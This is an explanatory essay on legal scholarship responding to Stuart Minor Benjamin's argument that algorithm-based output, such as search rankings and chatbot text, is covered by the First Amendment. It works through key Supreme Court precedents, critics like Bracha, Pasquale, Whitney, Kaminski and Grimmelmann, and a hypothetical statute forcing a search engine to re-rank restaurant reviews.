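# Scholarly answers to Stuart Minor Benjamin's argument that algorithmic output is speech

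## What does Benjamin argue, and where can it be disputed?

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Search engines, social media feeds and chatbots use algorithms, or computer instructions, to choose words and pictures for people, and American lawyers disagree about whether the results count as speech. If they do, a legislature that wants to regulate them must give courts a justification it would not otherwise need. In *Algorithms and Speech* (2013), Stuart Minor Benjamin, a law professor at Duke University, argued that Supreme Court precedent already extends First Amendment coverage to many algorithm-based decisions, and that excluding them would require either drawing an arbitrary line or changing a good deal of settled law. Tim Wu of Columbia Law School reached a contrasting conclusion in the same issue of the *University of Pennsylvania Law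 Review*. Several other scholars have since disputed Benjamin's premises, some in direct reply and others in arguments with other people.

### Coverage, protection and scrutiny

Wu's *Machine Speech* clearly separates two questions for a court hearing a free speech claim. The first is coverage, or whether the First Amendment applies to the law at all. The second is protection, or whether the law fails if the First Amendment does apply. The First Amendment is irrelevant to a city's ban on leaving old refrigerators on the pavement. It does cover handing out leaflets there, so if the city bans that, a judge must ask whether the city's reasons are good enough. The city might still win, for instance if it has only banned leafleting in the middle of a busy junction.

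Courts call this more demanding review heightened scrutiny, and it has grades. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies to laws that target speech for its content, the government must show a compelling interest and a law that fits it closely, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to laws that burden speech without regard to its content, the government must show an important interest and a burden on speech not much larger than that interest requires. If the First Amendment does not cover the activity, a judge generally asks only whether the law is rational, and the government nearly always wins. A dispute about coverage is therefore about who must justify the law, and resolving it does not by itself decide whether any particular law stands.

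### The five cases

Benjamin's argument is about what the Supreme Court has already decided, and the dispute over it keeps returning to five decisions.

The message test comes from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). In May 1970, a college student hung a US flag upside down from an apartment window, with a peace symbol taped to it, to protest the American move into Cambodia and the deaths a few days earlier at Kent State University. Washington State prosecuted the student for "improper use" of the flag. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, pointing to an intent "to convey a particularized message" and a great likelihood that viewers would understand it. The Court also repeated an earlier warning that conduct does not become speech just because someone means to express an idea by it.

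In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida statute that entitled any candidate attacked by a newspaper to a free reply, printed as conspicuously as the attack. The *Herald* had published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. The Court held that an order to publish is as much a command as an order not to publish. It said the statute would fail even if the reply cost the paper nothing and displaced no other material, because the statute intruded on the editors' function of choosing what to print. Lawyers call this kind of order compelled speech, because the government forces someone to convey a message that is not their own. The statute's defenders had argued that a few owners controlled what the public could read, as people now argue about search engines.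 The Court described that argument at length but still ruled for the newspaper.

*Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* concerned a 1992 statute that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. The Court agreed in 1994 that cable operators are speakers. According to the official summary in Pepperdine's *Constitutional Law Cases*, the rules required heightened scrutiny, but only at the intermediate level because they were content-neutral. The Court sent the case back for more facts, then upheld the rules in 1997 by five votes to four. *Turner* is therefore the standard example of coverage without protection, where the First Amendment applies but the regulation survives.

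In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the parade organisers acted as the editors. The free-speech organisation FIRE describes the question as whether a court could make the private veterans' council behind Boston's 1993 St Patrick's Day parade include a group it did not want. The justices ruled unanimously that a court could not. Choosing who marches is a way of speaking, even when the organisers have no single theme and write none of the banners.

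By contrast, the Court rejected the speech claim in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), or *FAIR*, again unanimously. Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities that restricted military recruiters, and an association of law schools objected that the condition made them host a message they rejected. The Court reasoned that a school is not speaking when it lends a room for job interviews, and that students can tell a recruiter's views from the school's.

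The Supreme Court has treated a newspaper, a cable company and a parade council as speakers when they arranged other people's material, but not a law school that hosted recruiters. Much of the argument about search engines is over whether they are more like the first three or the law school.

### The argument in five steps

In earlier work, Benjamin asked how hard it would be to expand the definition of speech to include the mere transmission of bits. In *Algorithms and Speech*, he asks how hard it would be to narrow the definition to exclude algorithms.

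1. **Take the case law as given.** In the introduction to the article, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *Prof. Stuart Benjamin on Algorithms and Speech*, he grants that one could reject the Supreme Court's decisions or read them narrowly. He chooses not to. He looks instead to "broadly accepted sources and forms of legal reasoning", which in this field means mainly those decisions.

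2. **The case law covers substantive communication.** This is his test for coverage: a message with content that a human sends and an audience can receive. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell in 2014, traces the test to *Spence* and reports his evidence for it, which is that the Court has never placed such a message outside the First Amendment once someone has actually sent it. (Kaminski thinks this false as history but right about current law.)

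3. **Editing communicates.** A person who selects, orders or leaves out material tells the audience something by doing so. Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk had argued in a 2012 white paper that search results resemble a newspaper editor's choices. Benjamin wanted more than a resemblance, and found the common element in the message that each sends.

4. **A computer in the middle does not remove the human message.** Duke Law Magazine's *AI and Speech* quotes the article's central sentence on this: as long as people make the editing choices that matter, "inserting computers into the process does not eliminate the communication".

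5. **So leaving algorithms out would be arbitrary, or would mean remaking the law.** One could say, for instance, that search results are only corporate speech, or only commercial speech. But newspapers are also companies that sell things, and a rule that excluded Google on that ground would exclude them too.

Benjamin's conclusion depends on weighing consequences as well as on logic. He is unhappy about how much regulation already has to pass heightened scrutiny, and he says that regulation of an "enormous and growing amount of activity" will have to. But he argues that adding algorithms is too small a step to justify overturning the doctrine. Someone who already thinks the doctrine has gone badly wrong will weigh that differently, and the five steps don't show that this person is mistaken.

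### The limits he accepts

Under Benjamin's test, the First Amendment does not cover an algorithm that sends no substantive message, such as the software that splits an email into packets and routes them. How much this limit excludes is open to argument, since Wu objects that even a car alarm sends a particular message that its audience understands.

Search companies, like newspapers, must also obey laws that apply to everybody, such as tax law, labour law and most antitrust law (the law against abuse of market power). By Kaminski's account, Benjamin sees no First Amendment problem in that. But the government may not ban or compel the substantive communication itself.

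Benjamin more tentatively suggests two further limits, which he calls areas of "genuine uncertainty" where courts worried about the First Amendment's reach might decline to apply it. The first is editing that is neither obvious nor disclosed to the reader. If a company reorders material but lets users believe that nobody has touched it, it is hard to say what message the reordering sends, and a company that wants an editor's rights may have to disclose that it edits. The second is a law that singles out speakers without regulating what they say, perhaps such as an energy rule that applied only to search companies' data centres.

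The disclosure limit matters more than its modest place in the article suggests. Much of the ranking on the internet is not obvious to the people who look at it, and few users could say what it favours. If courts applied this limit seriously, Benjamin's argument might cover much less than the "most algorithm-based editing" he claims, at least until companies changed their labels.

### The restatements of 2020 and 2023

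In *The First Amendment and Algorithms* (2020), a chapter of the *Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*, Benjamin argues that relying on an algorithm to communicate changes nothing under the First Amendment, given the Court's prevailing case law. Words or pictures that would be speech if a human produced them unaided are equally speech if they come from an algorithm that humans created. But he insists that humans must make the decisions underlying the output, and that "treatment as speech requires substantive editing by a human being". According to Kaminski, Benjamin had already acknowledged in his 2013 article that an artificial intelligence might one day stop being anyone's tool, and that its link to a human speaker might then be too weak for First Amendment coverage.

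In autumn 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, Benjamin told Duke Law Magazine that his argument still stood. In his view, the large language models behind such chatbots were "not reasoning on their own" and were still programs created by humans, who could produce the same output given enough time. He therefore thought a law regulating ChatGPT would raise the same First Amendment questions as one regulating Google's algorithms, and would face the same hurdle.

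These two statements differ, because in the 2020 chapter Benjamin asks whether humans made the decisions underlying an output, while in the 2023 remarks he relies on the fact that humans made the program. The two are nearly equivalent for a search engine whose engineers specify what should count in a page's favour. They may not be for a system trained on a vast body of text, because a company can build one without having decided, in any ordinary sense, what it will tell a particular user. The remarks also rest on a description of the technology as it stood in 2023, and a legal conclusion that depends on how much a model does by itself has to be checked again as models change.

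### A test case

Suppose a search company also publishes restaurant reviews, and Congress requires its search engine to rank a rival review site's page above its own whenever both have a page on the restaurant a user is looking for. The concern behind such a law is real. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, described regulators looking into whether Google adjusted its search mechanism to favour its own interests.

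Under Benjamin's argument, the First Amendment covers the ranking. People at the company decided what makes a page a good answer, and the list conveys their judgment about which pages deserve the user's attention first. The software only applies that judgment faster than any human could. Because the statute requires the company to convey a different judgment, much as Florida's law required the *Herald* to print Tornillo's reply, a court must apply heightened scrutiny.

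The company could still lose. Its lawyers would cite *Tornillo*, and the government's would cite *Turner*. *Turner* offers the government some support because this statute favors a page based on who owns it, regardless of whether the review is kind or harsh. The statute might survive intermediate scrutiny if the government had good evidence of harm to competition. Benjamin claims only that the government would have to make that case.

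Benjamin's limits would matter if the facts were slightly different. If the company presented its results as untouched by any preference but secretly moved its own pages up, the ranking would fall into the area he calls uncertain. An antitrust case would be harder. Suppose a court finds that the company broke an ordinary antitrust law and orders the same re-ranking as the remedy. The government could point out that the law applies to everyone, but the order would still compel a particular communication, which supports the company's side. Benjamin reportedly exempts "most" antitrust laws, and this may be the sort of case he leaves out.

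### Where critics press

His answer to the test case depends on three steps that other scholars do not accept.

One point of dispute is Benjamin's method. He reasons from decided cases and declines to ask what free speech is for, which Kaminski sees as an unstated bias towards the status quo. Because Benjamin announces this restriction at the outset, a critic who offers a better theory of free speech has not yet contradicted him. The critic must also show either that the cases are less settled than Benjamin thinks or that they are wrong enough to be worth disturbing. Much of the criticism that seems to answer his argument directly is about the purpose of free speech, which he set aside.

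Benjamin's claim that ranking is editing can be disputed on his own terms, because it depends on what *Tornillo*, *Hurley* and *FAIR* stand for. In *Search Engines and Free Speech Coverage*, Whitney and Simpson (2019) argue that search engines differ from newspapers in ways that undermine the comparison, and that other, equally available comparisons do not favour coverage. If they are right, the company in the test case may be closer to a law school providing interview rooms, as in *FAIR*, than to the *Herald*, the newspaper in *Tornillo*. Benjamin considers the point settled in his favour. In a May 2026 post, *Content Moderation and the First Amendment*, he wrote that the Supreme Court had "squarely so stated" in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media platforms.

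Benjamin also requires a human speaker, and critics attack this requirement from opposite directions. Massaro and Norton (2016), in *Siri-ously?*, find that free speech theory and doctrine are elastic enough that a speaker's humanness may no longer be logically essential. If so, his test excludes too much. Others doubt that a human is really speaking even in cases he would include. In the test case, this doubt becomes serious once the company's engineers stop writing the ranking rules themselves and train a system to predict which result each user will click.

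## Is ranking search results an editor's judgment?

Five years before Benjamin's article, the law professors Bracha and Pasquale (2008) reached roughly the opposite conclusion. In *Federal Search Commission*, they called for the law to stop search companies from manipulating their rankings, and they did not think the First Amendment prevented this. They also had a rival account of what a ranking is. Several of Benjamin's later critics start from that account and try to repair it.

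Pasquale and Bracha had a fairly narrow abuse in mind. Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposed their plan, described the abuse as a company deliberately and manually pushing down one website for illegitimate reasons, which is different from fighting spam. According to their abstract, which Goldman reprinted in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines* (2007), they expected neither competition nor new technology to prevent this. Careful users might restrain an abusive company a little, but a few firms dominated the market.

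Bracha and Pasquale answered the First Amendment objection in two ways. First, they argued that the First Amendment should not cover search results, because people use them without treating them as anybody's opinion. Second, they argued for a lower level of protection, citing *Turner*, where Congress could regulate cable companies even though they were speakers. Only the first argument contradicts Benjamin, who says that the First Amendment covers rankings. He can accept *Turner* as a guide to what a court should do once it finds that the First Amendment applies.

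### Editors and conduits

Goldman's main complaint was that they had little evidence of search companies doing any of this. In emails that Goldman published in *Bracha Responds re. Search Engine Regulation*, Bracha conceded that the evidence was "anecdotal at best" but said that outsiders could hardly get better. The companies keep their methods secret, trade secret law helps them do so, and courts that dismiss every complaint about rankings never make a company explain its rankings.

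Goldman then asked Bracha to replace "search engine" with "newspaper editor" throughout and see whether the analysis changed. Newspaper readers don't know why a story made the front page either. Bracha replied that a handful of companies controlled search to a degree no newspaper owner had matched. Search companies also called themselves conduits when they wanted immunity from liability for other people's material, and Bracha did not think they could then call themselves editors when they faced proposed regulation. Bracha also read *Tornillo* as depending on the association between a newspaper and what it prints. Most people don't associate Google with the pages it finds, just as they don't associate a telephone company with its customers' conversations.

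Goldman predicted that people would soon realise how actively search engines select, and that Bracha would then have trouble distinguishing *Tornillo*. This is a problem for any theory based on users' impressions, because a company could gain a constitutional right without changing anything it does. Bracha's reading of *Tornillo* is also doubtful, because the Court struck down the statute for interfering with the editors' choices even though few readers would have mistaken Pat Tornillo's reply for the *Herald*'s own opinion.

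In the test case, Congress orders a search company to rank a rival's restaurant reviews above its own. Bracha and Pasquale would not require Congress to give any special justification for the order. If a court held that the First Amendment covers search rankings, they would instead make the argument from *Turner* that Benjamin expects the government to make.

### Expression that people merely use

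Bracha and Pasquale call expression dialogical when an audience sees it as something to agree or argue with, and functional when the audience just uses it. A restaurant review that complains about cold soup is dialogical. A list of search results is functional for someone who types "Thai restaurant" and clicks on the first link, probably without forming an opinion of the list.

This distinction fits current law poorly. Volokh and Falk (2012), in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, a white paper commissioned by Google, pointed out that the First Amendment protects facts as well as opinions. Their examples included bestseller lists, cookbook recipes and the information in a mushroom encyclopedia, which readers rely on as fact to avoid being poisoned. Such books easily qualify as speech under Benjamin's test, which requires only that a person has sent a message that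 an audience can receive.

Heather Whitney, a former Google employee, and the philosopher Robert Mark Simpson took a middle position. Citing Benjamin's earlier work, they agree with him that an algorithm can carry dialogical expression. *Heather M. Whitney & Robert Mark Simpson* (Tushnet 2016), a set of notes from a conference session on a draft of their paper, records Benjamin's example of a billboard about the national debt. A computer may calculate the figure, but drivers can still take the sign as a complaint about government spending. Whitney and Simpson therefore think Bracha and Pasquale were wrong to treat whatever an algorithm encodes as functional. But contrary to Volokh and Falk, they think most search results are functional. Whitney doubts that many people run a search and think, "I now know Google's views on my query."

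On this view, the use of a computer no longer matters much, and the audience's understanding of the result is what counts. Benjamin could accept the point about computers, but he would resist the point about audiences, since a message can reach people who never ask whose it is.

### Where would a message test stop?

Whitney and Simpson direct most of their criticism at Volokh and Falk, who compare search companies with newspapers because both decide what to present and in what order. Whitney and Simpson respond that the American retailer Target also selects what to show its customers and arranges its shops to convey information, for instance about discounts. If arranging things to convey information is editing, then a shop's layout is speech, which they think "cannot be right". Counting arrangement only when the things arranged are themselves speech does not solve the problem, because a newspaper's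 list of the best restaurants in a city is speech even though restaurants are not.

Whitney (2018) extends the point to bookshops in *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy*. When the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children, it considered the rights of the games' creators and of the children who wanted to buy them, but did not ask whether a shop speaks by choosing its stock.

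Much of Whitney and Simpson's criticism of loose analogies does not apply to Benjamin, because he does not rest his case on a resemblance to newspapers. Their Target example still applies to him. They grant that Google's ranking sends a message that these websites are useful or relevant, but they say that Target sends a similar message about the products on its shelves. If a message that a person sends and an audience can receive is enough for First Amendment coverage, Benjamin has to explain why Target's shelves are different.

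Benjamin might say that a search is a question and the ranking is an answer in words, whereas a shopper who walks into Target hasn't asked anything. He could also cite the warning in *Spence* that meaning to express an idea is not enough. Those are reasonable replies, but they make his test depend mostly on the word "substantive", and he would still need to say how much content a message must have. A shop shelf labelled "our staff recommend" would surely pass, but an unlabelled shelf at eye level is a harder case, and many rankings are more like the unlabelled shelf.

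### Making room for someone else

Whitney also argues that, even if ranking were speech, a law that makes a company include something it dislikes does not necessarily force the company to say anything. The law schools in *FAIR* chose which employers to invite and organised the recruitment events. The government could still require them to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, and even to send scheduling emails for them, because the schools remained free to protest. A search company could likewise post a notice objecting to a page that the law made it list.

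*FAIR* helps the government in the test case, but less than it first appears. Congress asked the law schools to treat military recruiters equally, while the restaurant statute gives a rival first place. *FAIR* would be a much closer precedent for a law that only required the company to judge its rival's pages by the same criteria as its own.

Whitney and Simpson find further support in *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), in which a shopping centre had to let students collect signatures on its premises. The Court distinguished *Tornillo* by saying that a newspaper that must print replies may avoid controversial statements, which harms public debate. Whitney and Simpson see no such danger in forbidding a search company to remove websites. But the restaurant statute applies only when the company has published a page of its own, so the company could escape the duty by reviewing fewer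 restaurants. This resembles the danger the Court saw in *Tornillo*, that an editor could avoid having to print replies by criticising fewer candidates.

### "Jew Watch"

In 2004 the top Google result for the word "Jew" was an anti-Semitic site called Jew Watch. Benjamin describes the episode in *Algorithms and Speech*, and his critics took the example from him. Civil rights groups pressed Google to remove the site. Google replied that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes" (quoted in H2O's *Google Search for ‘Jew’*). It also posted a note saying the results did not reflect "the beliefs and preferences of those who work at Google".

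Whitney and Simpson contrast this with newspapers, which generally stand behind their editorial content. Whitney also cites an Italian citizen's successful defamation suit over Google's autocomplete function, which suggests endings for a half-typed search. It had added the Italian words for "con man" and "fraud" to the citizen's name. Google responded that the predictions were produced by algorithms and earlier users' searches, "not by Google itself". In another of Whitney's examples, one of Google's directors told a Senate subcommittee in 2017, "We're not a newspaper."

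Some of these objections barely weaken Benjamin's argument. A search company can detest a site and still judge it relevant to a query, just as a newspaper can print a letter it finds repellent. A company that calls its ranking objective is still vouching for it. Benjamin also seems not to have taken Google's note at face value, since a federal judge later cited the same pages of his article to support doubt that any search engine can be a neutral conduit.

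The harder problem for Benjamin is that he doubts whether the First Amendment covers editing that is hidden from the reader. Google edited its results but told users that its employees' preferences played no part. Facebook's list of trending news topics is an even better example. Facebook presented the list as topics that had recently become popular, but in 2016 contractors told Gizmodo that they had chosen topics and sources themselves, and that the company had told them not to publicise who they worked for. The list therefore involved plenty of the human editing that Benjamin requires, but users had little way of knowing about it.

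Whitney's evidence is therefore strongest as an argument about how broad Benjamin's existing exception is, and a company could avoid that exception by being open about how it ranks results. In the test case, a label such as "ranked by our editors' criteria, which favour our own reviews" would remove most of the basis for Whitney's argument about what users perceive, although it might also lose the company some users.

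### Starting from the purpose of free speech

A year after Benjamin's article, Bracha returned to the subject in *The Folklore of Informationalism* (2014), which argues against proponents of "search engine speech" in general. The article divides their claims by whose interests are at stake. Bracha says courts are right to scrutinise a law when doing so defends the people who search or the websites that want to be found, but calls search companies' claims to be speakers or editors in their own right "doctrinally uncertain and normatively baseless". Courts could deny those claims coverage, Bracha says, by developing tools they already have.

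That conflicts directly with Benjamin's claim that any exclusion of search results would require a "radical revamping" of the case law. Bracha concedes that recent Supreme Court decisions may give the companies some support, but does not think they settle the question.

Whitney and Simpson would sort search by subject, as judges already sort speech in defamation law. There, the First Amendment gives strong protection to statements about public officials and, on the account they quote, none to statements about purely private matters. Whitney and Simpson think the main purpose of free speech may be to let citizens govern themselves. On that view, the First Amendment would cover search engines when they deal with matters of political concern, but not when they mainly serve commerce or private communication. Whitney and Simpson get a similarly mixed result from Seana Shiffrin's theory, which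 protects speech so that individuals can develop and share their thoughts.

The restaurant statute would then face no First Amendment hurdle, while a law about results for a candidate's name would. That line is workable in those two cases but less so when someone searches for a restaurant whose owner is accused of underpaying the staff, and Benjamin would say it is the kind of arbitrary boundary he warned about. Defamation is also an imperfect model, because it concerns false statements that damage someone, and a search company that puts its own page first has not necessarily said anything false.

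Not everyone who starts from self-government reaches Whitney and Simpson's conclusion. At the 2016 session, Jack Balkin of Yale objected that search engines, more than anything else, help people become competent citizens, so a democratic theory would clearly cover Google. According to Tushnet (2016), Balkin thought the only remaining question would then be protection. Genevieve Lakier objected to Whitney's later paper on different grounds. According to Balkinization (2018), she thinks good analogies guide judges and limit their discretion, so courts should not give them up. This is close to Benjamin's reason for staying with precedent. A judge who starts from the purpose of free speech has to choose a purpose, and scholars have not agreed on one.

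In *Preventing a Posthuman Law of Freedom of Expression* (2018), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Pasquale cites Benjamin as predicting that courts will extend First Amendment coverage to artificial intelligence, including algorithmic data processing. Pasquale thinks they should not do so where companies secretly use algorithms to target people with messages. He believes the right to free speech exists mainly for human beings, and that software and platforms have at best a weaker claim to it. He wants Congress to require companies to disclose the data and algorithms behind such messages. If a company says its system is too complex to disclose, he thinks Congress should be able to ban the targeting, because protected speech "must bear some recognizable relation to human cognition".

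Pasquale's argument concerns what courts ought to do and mostly doesn't challenge Benjamin's reading of the cases. Their positions are closer than they look because both require a human editor, but they disagree about how directly that person must be connected to the output. In the test case, Pasquale would presumably offer the company little support, but his proposals mostly address secrecy and manipulation, and ordering a company to re-rank restaurant reviews goes further than requiring it to explain its rankings.

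### *Zhang v. Baidu*

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York considered several of these arguments in *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al* (2014). New York residents who described themselves as promoters of democracy in China sued Baidu, the Chinese search company, for keeping their writings out of its results in the United States. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case, holding that the First Amendment protects search results as speech, "at least in the circumstances presented here".

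Furman compared Baidu's choices with a newspaper editor's and cited Benjamin, along with Volokh and Falk, for the point that algorithms reflect their engineers' judgments. Blackman (2014), in *More Coverage of Search Engine First Amendment Case*, thought Furman had accepted Volokh's arguments "almost in their entirety". Furman treated Bracha and Pasquale as advocates of a lower level of protection based on *Turner*, and said he did not need to settle that debate. But he thought *Turner* was a poor fit, because a cable company controls the wire into a subscriber's home, whereas someone dissatisfied with Baidu can switch to Google or Bing with a click. He wrote that search companies "lack the physical power to silence anyone's voices", whatever their market share.

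The decision supports the company in the test case less strongly than it supports Baidu. The *Zhang* plaintiffs wanted to hold Baidu liable for favouring some political expression over others, which even Whitney and Simpson would probably treat as covered by the First Amendment. Furman left open whether general laws such as antitrust law can reach search engines without raising a First Amendment problem, and cited Benjamin and the white paper for contrasting views. He also allowed that results a company shows to advance its own commercial interests might count as commercial speech, which receives less protection. Results that favour a search company's own restaurant reviews are a fair example.

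A federal court in Florida was less cautious three years later. Google had removed 231 websites belonging to clients of e-ventures, a firm that helps sites rise in search results, and e-ventures accused it of unfair competition. The court first let the case go ahead because of the alleged anticompetitive motive. It then ruled for Google, holding that the First Amendment protects such decisions "whether they are fair or unfair, or motivated by profit or altruism". Whitney objects that advertising is also speech, yet the law routinely forbids unfair and deceptive advertising. Benjamin's position does not require the Florida result, since he accepts that most antitrust law applies to search companies as it does to newspapers.

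### The exception for monopolists

Scholars have kept looking for a way around the editorial precedents since *Moody v. NetChoice*. The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) describes an article by Kyle Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein, who argue that the doctrine of editorial discretion distorts the debate about regulating platforms and propose a different framework. In 2026 Benjamin wrote that the strongest limiting proposal was to exclude editing by monopolists, but he declined to adopt it. That proposal takes up the concern about concentrated power that Bracha had pressed on Goldman in 2007.

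The two most relevant precedents both weigh against denying monopolists First Amendment protection. In *Tornillo*, the Supreme Court struck down Florida's statute despite the complaint about concentrated newspaper ownership. That complaint had some basis at the time. Michael Madison, a law professor who joined the exchange on Goldman's blog, noted that a number of American cities were left with only one or two newspapers during the 1960s. In *Turner*, the cable companies' control over what reached people's homes helped justify regulating them, but the Court still treated them as speakers. An exclusion for monopolists would make such control a reason not to apply the First Amendment at all, rather than a reason to uphold a law under it.

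The difference would matter in the test case if the search company were a monopolist. With the exclusion, Congress would need only a rational reason to dictate the order of the restaurant pages. It could also dictate the order of pages about a senator, unless another First Amendment claim, such as one by the users or the websites, prevented this. Under Benjamin's approach, the company's dominance would still count, but the government would have to present it as evidence in court.

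## Are listeners' interests enough without a human speaker?

Margot Kaminski gave the most direct answer to Benjamin in a 2014 review for Jotwell, a year after his article. She found him convincing on search results under current doctrine, and took *Zhang v. Baidu* as a sign that judges would agree. Her doubts were about algorithms other than search. Benjamin had based his argument on algorithms that do roughly what their programmers intend, and she thought this model ran into trouble "right where the questions get most interesting", when nobody can point to a person who meant the message.

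Kaminski observes that a court deciding what the First Amendment covers can consider the speaker, as Benjamin mostly does, or whether people already treat the medium as a way of communicating. It can also consider the message's value, though the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to do so when someone meant to speak. Or it can consider the audience. The audience plays a small part in Benjamin's test, since listeners only have to be able to tell that somebody is communicating.

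### The Tolstoy Bot

Kaminski's example is an autonomous program, the Tolstoy Bot, whose novels readers cannot tell from human ones. If a state banned these novels, the First Amendment would probably not apply under Benjamin's test, because no person chose the plot or the words and so no human sent the message that readers receive. Wanting to protect the incomes of human novelists would then be reason enough for the ban. A court that started from the readers' interests would view the ban differently, because readers lose books just as they would if the state had censored Tolstoy. Kaminski expects readers to call the ban censorship.

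The disagreement shrinks when people choose which of the bot's novels to publish. If a publisher reads a thousand and prints ten, Benjamin's own argument treats that selection as communication. The tests clearly give different results only when the bot sends a novel straight to the reader who asked for it and nobody else looks at it first. This was a thought experiment in 2014, but people now use chatbots in roughly this way.

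Kaminski concludes that a test based on the speaker may be too narrow, because it leaves out the bot's novels, and too inclusive, because a company might gain coverage merely by claiming to have a message. Benjamin partly answers the second objection, since he doubts that hidden editing counts as speech. He says less about the bot's readers, noting only that the Supreme Court has never had to decide a case like theirs.

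Kaminski also notes that some speech loses its protection only if the speaker had a certain state of mind. A senator who sues for libel, for instance, must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. If the bot libels a senator, it is unclear whose knowledge should count. Courts could avoid that question by leaving the bot's writing unprotected, but they would then have to distinguish it from human writing without weakening protection for human writing. She therefore suspects that some settled law will have to change whatever the courts decide. If she is right, Benjamin's main reason for following the existing cases is weaker for autonomous programs than for search engines.

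### Coverage without a speaker

In 2016, Massaro and Norton asked about speech with no "locatable and accountable human creator", a question Benjamin had deferred. Kaminski joined them for the sequel, *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0* (Massaro, Norton and Kaminski 2017). Their work goes beyond Benjamin's argument more than it answers it. It concerns "strong AI", meaning hypothetical machines that can actually think.

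They go through the usual reasons for protecting speech and find that most concern the audience. Speech helps citizens govern themselves, exposes people to ideas and knowledge, and informs their choices about their own lives. A machine's analysis of a city budget could do all of this for a resident who reads it. Scholars call these theories positive because they value speech for the good it does.

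Negative theories of free speech start from distrust of government. They hold that officials are poor judges of which speech does more harm than good and are tempted to silence their critics, so courts should stop them from choosing which speech to allow. On this view, a mayor who suppresses a budget analysis because it is embarrassing is just as dangerous when a machine wrote it.

The main exception is the view that free speech exists so that speakers can express themselves. Massaro and Norton predicted that AI would put supporters of this view under growing pressure to say who counts as a speaker.

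The 2017 article also finds little sign in the doctrine that a speaker must be human. The law professor Ann Bartow goes through its argument in *Could There Be Free Speech for Electronic Sheep?* (2017). Corporations already have speech rights. Emotion can't be the requirement, because the First Amendment protects cruel speech however much it hurts. Animals would still be excluded, since people don't make them to serve human needs for information, as they do computers. In libel cases, judges might treat an AI as a dependent legal person, and someone could unplug it if it lost. That only partly answers Kaminski's earlier question, because unplugging a machine doesn't help a court decide whether it knew that a statement was false. In the later *Constructing AI Speech*, Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones point to other areas of law where an AI's lack of human intent causes no difficulty.

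These arguments show that the First Amendment could cover strong AI, a weaker claim than Benjamin's that the cases already cover search engines. Massaro and Norton say that current theory and doctrine pose "surprisingly few barriers" to coverage, which they call possible but not inevitable. A judge could accept everything they say about the purposes of free speech and still wait for the Supreme Court to stop requiring a human speaker.

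Their discussion also fits today's chatbots imperfectly. They did not fully anticipate language models that converse like people while following rules set by private companies, as *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) points out. The budget analysis might come from a system whose owner has told it to soften criticism of mayors. The reader has an interest in receiving the analysis and in knowing about the instruction.

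### Regulating for the listener's sake

If speech deserves coverage because it serves an audience, there is also a good argument for laws that protect the audience from that speech. In advertising law, courts protect truthful advertisements because consumers benefit from the information, and they let governments ban misleading ones for the same reason. Doctors likewise have to tell their patients certain facts.

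In *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018), Norton applied this reasoning to *Robotica*, a book by Ronald Collins and David Skover. Collins and Skover would cover a robot's speech whenever the recipient finds it meaningful and potentially useful, whether or not the robot intends anything. Norton agrees about coverage, but points out that listeners want different things. Internet trolls enjoy abuse because its targets don't, so counting the trolls' pleasure as utility leaves out the people they torment. Cheap automated speech also makes it easier to deceive people in bulk. Norton cites evidence that Russian bots targeted American voters in 2016.

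Norton proposes letting governments require speakers to disclose that a message comes from a robot. People use the source of a message to judge how much to trust it, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld laws that make campaign donors and speakers identify themselves. A state could then let the Tolstoy Bot's novels circulate but require "written by a machine" on the cover. Norton does not cite Benjamin, who also considers disclosure but thinks a company that hides its editing may have no First Amendment claim at all. Norton would let the First Amendment cover the robot's speech and still uphold the duty to label it.

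Advertising law has worked less well in practice than in theory. Norton acknowledges that judges developed advertising doctrine to help consumers, and that companies now use it to attack privacy laws and disclosure rules meant to protect them. Bartow calls the doctrine a "morass" and finds no explanation of why courts would do better with AI. The same problem affects Bracha's position that courts may defend the people who search but not the search company, because the company is usually the one in court and will say it is acting for its users.

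### Search engines as advisers

James Grimmelmann, another law professor, gives a more specific account of what listeners need from a search engine. In *Speech Engines* (2014), he compares search engines to advisers, rejecting the views that they are neutral conduits or mainly editors. People who search want help finding other people's speech that serves their goals. Because those goals differ, there is no absolute standard for a correct ranking, and a court cannot hold a company liable merely for choosing a "wrong" one. But an adviser owes its client loyalty, so users may complain if a search company deliberately misleads them about what it considers relevant.

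Grimmelmann develops the point in *Listeners' Choices Online* (2025), where he distinguishes internet companies by what they do. Email providers deliver messages and video sites host videos. The law can often require such services to accept every speaker, because one person's video rarely displaces another's. Search engines select content for listeners, who use them to divide their limited attention among competing speakers, so when one page moves up in the results, another must move down. Grimmelmann thinks the First Amendment mostly forbids laws that guarantee speakers a place in search results.

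The restaurant statute from the test case is a law of that kind. Grimmelmann would presumably reject it because it would override the preferences of users who like the company's reviews better. Benjamin's argument leads to a similar result, but Grimmelmann reaches his without deciding whether the company speaks when it ranks. He sets aside intermediaries' own speech and refers readers to an earlier article by Benjamin on that subject.

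Now suppose the company's own tests show that users find the rival's page more helpful. Its engineers add a hidden bonus that lifts the company's page to the top, but the company still tells the public that it ranks by helpfulness alone. A court could find that the company lied about its own assessment without deciding who writes better restaurant reviews. Grimmelmann would allow regulation here, and the natural remedy would be to make the company remove the bonus or admit to it.

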